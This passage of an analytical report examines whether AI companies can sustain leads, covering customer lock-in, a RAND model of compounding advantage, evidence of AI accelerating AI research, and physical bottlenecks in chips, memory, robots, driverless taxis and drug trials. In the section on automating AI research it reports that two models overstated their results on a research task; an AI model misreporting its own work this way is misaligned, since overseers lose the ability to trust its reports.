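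However, a new agent might do most of the moving itself if it could copy the old one's records. Whether personal agents lock people in will therefore depend partly on whether providers must let customers take their data with them. The OECD recommends that governments promote systems that work together, and warns that if governments act late, a few companies may already be entrenched.

Companies can also keep customers by bundling AI with something else those customers need. The OECD warns that security worries about agents could force some firms to buy AI and cybersecurity together. This would help companies that already sell both, such as Microsoft and Google, even if their models were slightly worse. Bundling could make model quality less important, which could end the frequent changes of leader and might leave the developers of today's best models behind.

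Long contracts have so far tied providers to their suppliers much more than they have tied customers to providers. In June, Anthropic's customers had contracted for future service worth less than two months of its sales at October's rate. If providers used discounts to persuade large customers to sign for several years, fewer buyers would be free to switch to a newcomer with a better model.

A provider can also offer selected customers early access to its best model. The OECD warns that selective access could favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. A bank that gets a powerful model three months before its competitors has a strong reason to stay with the provider, because it would lose that early access by leaving. Early access works this way only while other providers cannot match the model, so it is better at extending a lead than at creating one.

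Customers' data might help a leader too. Egan and colleagues note that AI companies generally do not train on business customers' data, which makes conversations with consumers more valuable for improving models. But these conversations do not seem to be decisive, because Anthropic has caught up with or passed OpenAI, which has nearly five times as many paying consumers in the United States.

Money may protect a provider more reliably than data. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings, equipment and other capital in 2025 and, according to forecasts in the OECD's brief, will spend $660 billion in 2026. Companies with this much money can survive a disappointing model and try again, so the same few could stay at the top for years even if none led for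 more than a few months at a time. The OECD points out that search engines and social media also became concentrated gradually.

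## Would automated AI research make leads grow?

Leads in model quality have been short partly because rivals could repeat what the leader's researchers had done. If AI took over the research, the leader's better model would also do better research, which might widen the lead, although imitation would still tend to narrow it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, works out how strong each effect would have to be for a lead to grow.

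Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as one where a leader's gains keep compounding, so that a follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter. It is a weaker notion than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it concerns wealth rather than force. His leader and follower are economic blocs, such as groups of allied countries, but the same reasoning helps in thinking about companies.

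### Three gaps that feed one another

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, *x*, is how much better the leader's AI is at useful work. The deployment gap, *z*, is how much more the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap, *h*, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so 1.39 means four times as much.

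Once the leader's initial head start has ended, and as long as there is enough hardware, the gaps change each year by these amounts:

change in *x* = λx × *x* + β × *z*

change in *z* = ρ × *x* + λz × *z*

change in *h* = μ × *y* + λh × *h*

Here *y* is the gap in income per person. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, and capital costs the same in both blocs, *y* equals *x* + *z*.

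| Coefficient | Meaning | Range Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of a technology gap on itself: negative if imitation shrinks it, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the follower catches up in using AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology, for example by supplying data | 0 to 1 |
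| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A λ of −0.14 would halve a gap in about five years if nothing else affected it.

### Plentiful hardware and scarce hardware

Suppose hardware is plentiful and both λx and λz are negative, so each gap would close if left alone. The two gaps can still keep each other open. A deployment gap of 1 supports a technology gap of β/|λx|, the size at which learning from use exactly balances imitation. That technology gap in turn supports a deployment gap ρ/|λz| times as large. If the deployment gap comes back from this round trip larger than it started, the lead grows, which happens when

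βρ > λx × λz.

In Sytsma's ranges, λz is negative, so the right side of this condition is below zero and any positive λx meets it. The technology gap then grows even if the leader learns nothing from wider use.

When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot use more AI than its chips can run. Learning then depends on the hardware gap, and the lead has to sustain itself by another route. Better technology raises income, income pays for chips, and the chips allow more use, from which the technology improves. The lead now grows if

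βμ > λx × (λh + μ).

The μ on the right is there because extra hardware also raises income directly, and some of that income buys more hardware.

Sytsma's "stable gap" example sets all three λs to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.08, which is greater than λx × λz = 0.0225, so the gap widens, eventually doubling about every five years. With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.01, which is less than −0.15 × −0.10 = 0.015, so the gap stays bounded. It shrinks with a half-life of about 32 years, so slowly that few people in the follower's economy would notice.

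The "development flywheel" example has faster imitation, with all three λs at −0.2, but much stronger learning and investment. β and ρ are both 0.9, and μ is 0.1. The lead grows even when hardware is scarce, though it doubles every four and a half years instead of every year. The table applies both tests to Sytsma's four examples.

| Example | Plentiful hardware | Result | Scarce hardware | Result |
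|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall (AI progress stalls) | 0.005 < 0.0625 | Shrinks | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | Widens | 0.01 < 0.015 | Shrinks very slowly |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | Widens | 0.09 > 0.02 | Widens |
| Intelligence explosion (λx = 0.1) | 0.01 > −0.01 | Widens | 0.015 > 0.005 | Widens |

A chip shortage can therefore protect a follower, but only if the leader's extra income buys few extra chips or the leader learns little from using them. Slow investment protects the follower even less. Sytsma finds that when hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't stop it.

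### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody has measured β or ρ for advanced AI, so Sytsma drew random values from his ranges and simulated 4,000 races over 20 years. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond quickly or slowly. The table shows how often the lead was the kind that closes, and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

| Head start | Lead closes, fast investment | Lead closes, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
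|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In the remaining races the lead was growing slowly, and the leader's income was only about 30 percent higher on average after 20 years. The strength of the feedback determined how often the lead closed. A longer head start hardly changed that, though it made extreme gaps more common.

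Of the 2,024 races that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, meaning that the leader's technology sped up its own improvement. Another 80 reached it mainly by investing income in hardware, and two through the feedback loop between use and learning alone. Even with a positive λx, a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average.

These shares depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. Five eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the races should have had a positive value. Roughly 78 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. If a positive λx had only a one-in-ten chance and everything else stayed the same, about 13 percent of races would reach a 100-fold gap instead of half.

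Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to build more computing capacity. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. He applied each policy to races that had reached a 100-fold gap without it and counted how many no longer reached that gap by year 20.

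| Policy | Strength | Avoided, positive λx | Avoided, other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in races with self-reinforcing research (a positive λx) and 6.9 years in the others. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the self-reinforcing races, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early. It fits the other races less well, because strong denial worked there almost regardless of which of the earlier starting points was used. The figures for those other races also come from only about 80 cases.

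The policies did poorly against self-reinforcing research partly because of how Sytsma defined them. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but the simulations used values of λx as high as 0.50. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would have worked more often.

### From blocs to companies

A lagging company has ways to catch up that a lagging bloc may not. It can hire the leader's staff, buy from the same chip suppliers, and pay for computing with money its AI didn't earn, such as Google's advertising profits or OpenAI's funding from investors. A company's hardware therefore depends less on its AI sales than μ implies. β is probably low for companies too, because Anthropic caught up with OpenAI despite having far fewer consumers to learn from. ρ may be high, since customers respond strongly to quality.

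Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task. This removes the weak links that, in Jones and Tonetti's work, keep abundant machine thinking from raising output very much. In an appendix, he relaxes the assumption and finds that a lasting advantage is still possible, but that using more AI adds less to income while people still do much of the work. He also keeps every coefficient constant. If catching up became easier as the gap grew, because the follower had more to copy, a gap that widens forever in his model could instead level off at a large but finite size.

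In Sytsma's equations, extra hardware improves the technology only by allowing more people to use it. This simplification matters especially for AI companies, because they also use chips to test ideas and train new models. That work took most of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026. In the equations, λx has to stand for everything that happens inside the laboratory, including any shortage of chips for experiments.

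### A software intelligence explosion

Sytsma took his highest value for λx from a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* In a software intelligence explosion, AI finds better algorithms, which make it a better researcher, and progress keeps accelerating without new chips. Eth and Davidson estimate that better software has recently had the same effect as doubling the available computing power every six months. They think fully automating AI research could plausibly make software progress three to six times as fast.

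To get from there to λx, Sytsma assumed a fourfold speed-up, counted half of software progress as relevant to the wider economy, and supposed that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive imitation. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53 a year, which he rounded down to 0.5. (The 1.4 is the yearly growth rate that corresponds to a six-month doubling time.)

This step is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. If the leader's research runs four times as fast as the follower's, the logarithmic gap grows by the same amount every year. The term λx is proportional to the gap, so it adds more each year as the gap grows. The two calculations agree only when the gap equals 1. A fixed speed-up widens a lead for as long as the follower lacks it, but the runaway growth in Sytsma's simulations requires research that keeps accelerating.

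Whether research would accelerate depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose each doubling of software quality makes research twice as productive, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months. The formula implies infinitely many doublings within two years, so something would have to slow progress before then. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, progress slows from the start, with the first three doublings taking 6, 7.5 and 9.4 months.

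In the accelerating case, a lead can grow in capability while staying the same length in months, even without secrecy. Suppose a follower goes through exactly the same steps as the leader, three months later. When the leader completes its first doubling, the follower is half a doubling behind, so the leader's software is 1.4 times as good. By the leader's fifth doubling, the follower is still three months behind, but the leader's software is 2.7 times as good. The leader's advantage in capability would shrink again if progress levelled off before the leader had used it to gain something more lasting.

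### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. A company with a million AI researchers and the same number of chips as before would have many more ideas than it could test. In the accelerating example, suppose each doubling of software quality made research only 1.4 times as productive because the researchers had to wait for chips. Successive doublings would then take 6, 6.4 and 6.9 months, so progress would slow down and there would be no explosion.

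In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published around the launch of GPT-5, Davidson himself called limited computing power "the strongest objection". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, said that automating researchers would be useful but would not produce enormous progress by itself.

Some algorithms also show their value only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that could not enlarge its training runs would miss most of that gain. Estimates of past software progress may include such gains and so overstate what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks the overstatement is small because companies probably measure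 their algorithms every few months, but he is guessing at how they measure them and asks them to publish the data.

If access to chips does limit research, automation would most help the companies that already have the most computing power. That could favour Google over a smaller company with a slightly better model. The size of each company's data centres, and the time needed to build more, would also be an important limit on how fast any lead could grow.

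### Signs of faster research in 2026

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's help caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

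Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

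Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: a more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. He also thinks the second is somewhat stronger, because research has already become about twice as fast without running short of chips. That rules out the strictest bottleneck views, on which extra labour achieves little without extra computing power. A chip shortage could still slow research later, and he thinks an explosion "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

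Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, but this could have happened without AI doing any of the research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts that a pseudonymous blogger still updates, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The blogger suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from the same technique later. METR also thinks that causes other than AI's help probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

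On either explanation, OpenAI moved ahead after its speed-up, then lost its lead when Anthropic caught up after its own. If AI research had already been strongly self-reinforcing, OpenAI's lead should have grown. But AI was a much weaker researcher in 2024 than it is now.

Results on other measures of capability are mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. By August, according to the think tank IFP, Epoch AI's tests showed no further recent speed-up, though Anthropic's own tests did.

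OpenAI's data on pretraining loss show a much larger change. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures OpenAI published for 13 models tested on OpenAI's own computer code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

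Automated AI researchers may have found the improvements, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of delayed human research and computing power it had not been able to use. If so, much of the fall came from catching up, and the new rate should not last.

Pretraining loss also does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and reinforcement learning is a large part of training. METR researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This could explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while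 broad capability indexes did not. A sevenfold change in the loss trend therefore does not mean that useful abilities are improving seven times as fast.

Google DeepMind saw much less change. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind attributed one Gemini 4 model's unusually good score to more computing and investment. But in an interview published by The News International on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed since October, or he may have been using a looser standard than the report did. The report is better evidence because it is based on measurements.

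Writing code faster does not speed up research by the same amount. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the result. In July, METR (2026) calculated that AI had probably made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive, which was consistent with Anthropic's statement that its research as a whole had sped up by "well short of" a factor of two.

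AI was also still poor at inventing new training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to devise a method as good as a recent human invention they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so the test could not show whether they would have invented it.

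This evidence makes faster research at the leading companies quite likely. It gives less reason to think that one of them is pulling ahead of the other, because Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to be accelerating. If they speed up together, the gap between them may not change, but companies whose AI is worse at research could fall further behind both.

### Renting the leader's researcher

A rival may be able to buy access to the leader's AI researcher instead of building one. Suppose a company spends $30 billion on three generations of models, each helping to design the next, and then sells access to the third. A rival could use that model to help design a fourth without paying for the first three. Self-improving AI would then help a fast follower at least as much as the leader. This goes further than distillation, because the follower uses the model to do research.

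The follower would still need chips for experiments and for the final training run. It would also pay the leader, which could spend the money on more chips. A company with plenty of computing power but mediocre algorithms, such as xAI, would gain more from this approach than a start-up short of both computing power and algorithms.

The leader can also hold back its best model, as in the scenario Kokotajlo described, or sell only finished products that the model has made. If the public model is always one generation behind, a follower that uses it for research works with an older model than the leader does. The leader could also limit how much outsiders use the model, which would hinder large-scale AI research because it would take a great deal of computing. Or it could forbid customers to use the model for competing research, though it may be hard to tell a rival's experiments from an ordinary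 customer's programming. All these defences would fail if somebody stole the model's weights.

Companies have already begun to guard this kind of knowledge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI was more open with its loss data, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that publication would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

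Pachocki published the data to support a plan that could shorten leads. Kaplan describes it as a set of common limits, based on loss and other measurements. No laboratory would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. The leader would reach each limit first and might have to wait there while its rivals caught up. λx thus depends partly on companies' choices. Selling the best research model or pausing at a shared limit would lower it, and keeping the model secret while racing ahead would raise it.

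## How fast does physical work move now?

A company that keeps its best research model to itself still runs it on chips that other firms make, in buildings that usually need electricity from someone else. AI companies have been spending enormous sums to get more chips and powered buildings as fast as they can, so their building boom is a good test of how far money and ingenuity can speed up physical work.

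### Chips, buildings and power

AI data centres can be built quickly. In 2024, xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into Colossus, which then had 100,000 Nvidia processors. The company says this took 122 days. It brought in gas turbines on trailers because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, tracks such sites by satellite. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled about every 11 months or faster.

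That is slightly faster than Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy using today's production methods. But data centres started from a small base and could take electricians, turbines and memory chips from other industries, which an economy trying to double all its industries at once could not do.

The equipment in a data centre and the power line that feeds it take much longer than the building. IEA (2026) gives the following waiting times.

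| What a data centre needs | Usual wait | What people could change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from a new factory | About 2 years before the factory opens | Firms can start more factories at once, but each still takes time to build |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | Manufacturers can add capacity |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Manufacturers can add capacity |
| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places | Regulators can change the queue, the studies and the permits |

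Physics explains only a little of these delays. A chip needs about three months in the factory because it goes through hundreds of steps in order. But a gas turbine takes far less than five years to build, and most of the wait is for the manufacturer to fill earlier orders. Turbine makers could build more factories, but they remember the early 2000s, when a boom in gas power ended and left them with factories they did not need.

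Rules and habits cause much of the delay in connecting to the grid. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide, including power plants and batteries as well as data centres. It estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. For example, a data centre might connect years earlier by agreeing to use less power on the few days when the grid is full.

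Developers can also generate their own power, as xAI did. But to be reliable, a site that relies on gas has to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it would otherwise need, and it has to wait for turbines. By the IEA's count, only about a fifth of such projects in the United States have begun clearing land or building.

Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Developers could avoid some of this opposition by building in the desert, but they seem to want to be near cities. Kauf (2026) notes in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres then under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

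The IEA's forecast has barely changed during a year of remarkable progress in AI. Earlier in 2026, it expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Its World Energy Outlook, published in November, puts the 2030 figure at about 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back near-term growth. On the main Texas grid, the queue of large projects waiting to connect, mostly data centres, grew more than 3.5-fold between 2024 and 2026.

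Amodei thought the industry might add 300 gigawatts of computing in 2029, whereas the IEA's central forecast is for about 20 gigawatts of new AI servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling. The agency has often underestimated fast-growing industries, notably solar power, so 20 may well be too low. But analysts it cites think current production of high-bandwidth memory, the kind AI chips use, can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new servers a year through 2027. For the industry to add 300 gigawatts in 2029, memory makers would need to produce about twelve times as much, in factories they would have to start building by 2027.

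### Who gets the scarce memory

High-bandwidth memory takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and each generation of AI chips uses more of it. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Supply agreements and AI orders that buyers have already locked in take about half of the world's memory capacity, and in December the market researcher IDC forecast that the shortage would not ease until the second half of 2028 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Earlier in the year, the IEA had cited an IDC forecast that the shortage would last at least until late 2027.

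AI companies' demand for memory is raising costs for phone buyers. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. AI companies needed only a year or two to take a large share of the world's memory from phone makers, but new factories will take longer to replace it. A company with a short lead could probably also outbid other users of existing steel, land or engineers much faster than it could add to the supply.

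The memory shortage holds back every provider, because no amount of money can increase the factories' capacity by next month. A helium shortage would also hold them all back, because chip factories need helium for cooling and cannot easily replace it. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 war in the Middle East damaged its plants.

Each provider's share of a fixed supply depends on who ordered first. A newcomer with an excellent model in 2027 would find much of the memory already sold, which helps today's leading companies. But contracts also make it harder for the leader to pull ahead, because it could not double its computing capacity within months of a breakthrough unless others gave up theirs.

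### Five million robots

An AI would need robots or people to do physical work outside its own data centres. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics' September 2026 announcement of its yearly count, puts the number of industrial robots at 5 million at the end of 2025, 9 percent more than a year before. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots during the year, perhaps a third of which replaced robots that went out of service.

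About 3.6 billion people have jobs, roughly 700 for every industrial robot. At 9 percent growth a year, the number of robots doubles in eight years. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, a rise of about 7 percent a year. That is far below the yearly doubling that an industrial explosion would need, though a forecast based on past orders from car and electronics makers would probably miss the start of one.

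China installed 354,000 of the robots, or 59 percent, and the United States installed about 38,500. Even if an American company had an AI that could run any machine, the Chinese government might deny it access to most of the new robots.

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster from almost nothing, though nobody knows exactly how fast. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) quotes one research firm's count of 19,100 worldwide, Counterpoint Research's count of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Counterpoint says shipments nearly quadrupled in a year. It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to a Chinese financial news report, 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

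More than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research, education and collecting training data, according to Counterpoint's figures in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, or about 4,000 robots in total. Factories install roughly 80 ordinary industrial robots for each of those 4,000 humanoids.

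If humanoid shipments kept quadrupling every year, they would pass 800,000 in 2028 and overtake industrial robots. Makers can clearly expand production. AgiBot, the largest, had built 20,000 humanoids by September and shipped 9,700 of them in the first half of the year. But the company told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that building a working prototype, designing for mass production, and setting up a supply chain with quality control and maintenance are separate challenges. Demand is also uncertain, because parks and shops that want robots to greet visitors will not need millions of them.

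### Better control of slow machines

The software that controls robots has improved much faster than the number of robots has grown. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, October 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. It produced a very good painting on the fifth attempt.

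Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, found the same jump across five sets of test tasks (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August, then to 43 percent in the next three months. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of systems built specifically to control robots. If the best robot controller is the best general model, a provider that leads in software also leads in robotics, without having built a robot. Google is also pursuing the specialised approach, and Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents a new control model as the company's most capable.

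Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues, the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark within a year, at about $12 per task. That projection extrapolates from only three months of progress. Most tasks on real robots are still unsolved, and the robots are slow.

A robot that succeeds at each task 80 percent of the time will get through ten in a row only 11 percent of the time. To complete all ten in nine runs out of ten, it needs about 99 percent reliability on each task. Homes are harder still. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports results from the robot maker Figure, which says its humanoids completed 56 percent of trials, such as making a bed or folding towels, in 30 homes they had not seen before. Without a large set of data on human behaviour, the rate was 9 percent.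 That is an impressive improvement, but few people would accept a 44 percent failure rate in housework.

No law of physics limits any of this, since people do all these tasks with slower reflexes than a robot's. The number of robots depends on capital, and their skill depends on software that a company can copy to every compatible machine overnight. Reliability takes longer, because engineers have to run a robot thousands of times to find the failures that happen once in a thousand runs.

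### Self-driving taxis

Driverless taxis are an example of how long that last part can take. In 2007, several driverless cars completed a 60-mile course through mock city traffic in a competition run by the American military's research agency. Google began a driverless car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. It therefore took 13 years to get from a convincing demonstration to a small public service, and 17 years to get to one in a large, difficult city.

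Growth since then has been quick. Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 by February 2026, doubling about every seven months. It had around 2,500 cars in late 2025 and served six American metropolitan areas by February 2026. Baidu runs a service of similar scale in China. But Uber arranges roughly 270 million trips a week worldwide, about 670 for every Waymo ride.

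Much of the delay came from the difficulty of proving that a car is safe. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving this would take. In the United States, crashes kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

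Statistics determine how many test miles are needed, but a company with 2,500 cars could drive them in six months. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no company can responsibly start with that many unproven cars, so the fleet has to grow in steps. Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so their rate can be measured sooner. Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, fewer than Kalra and Paddock asked for, and reported about 90 percent fewer serious injuries than human drivers would have caused.

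Regulators and the public also affected the pace. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. Human driving remains legal although it kills about 40,000 Americans a year. If a government judged both kinds of driver by the same standard, driverless taxis would probably spread faster, though the government would still want evidence from miles driven first.

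### Ten years of drug trials

Developing a drug takes longer than almost anything else a company might do with an AI, and the industry keeps good records of how that time is spent. The trade association BIO and two partners studied trials between 2011 and 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021). Phase 1 trials mainly test safety in a small group, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with existing treatment or a placebo in a large group.

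| Stage | Average time | Drugs that go on to the next stage | Has AI shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | | Yes, to about a year at one company |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Little |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Little |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Little |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | Little |

The first row uses figures from Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI. Insilico says its 22 programmes between 2021 and 2024 took 13 months on average to reach a drug candidate, compared with two and a half to four years for ordinary programmes. Cutting this stage from three years to one would shorten the whole process from 13.5 years to 11.5, or by about 15 percent.

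Insilico took rentosertib, its drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, from the choice of a biological target to testing in people in under 30 months. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result was promising, but the trial was too small to settle whether the drug works. Although treatment lasted only 12 weeks, about two years passed between the first patient's first dose and publication, mostly because hospitals had to find suitable patients, follow them and analyse the results.

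Other results are mixed. In December 2025, the Japanese company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists designed with heavy use of physics simulations and machine learning, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Earlier that year, the American company Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain that it selected using AI, after longer observation failed to confirm the early signs of benefit.

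AI may improve the success rate of drug development more than its speed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1 and four of ten had passed phase 2. If those rates held up in larger numbers, about 18 percent of drugs entering trials would reach patients instead of 8 percent, and each would still take about ten years. Ten drugs is a very small sample, though, and companies may have chosen easier targets for their first attempts.

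The covid vaccines show how much of the ten years people can cut if they want to. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, the phases of the trial overlapped, and 30,000 people volunteered. Biology accounted for most of the remaining time. Volunteers needed two doses four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait until enough of them had caught the disease to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups.

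A trial for a slow disease cannot go that fast, because researchers have to wait to see whether patients get worse. But regulators can shorten their review. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration began a programme that aims to review selected drugs in one or two months instead of about a year.

### Laboratories that run themselves

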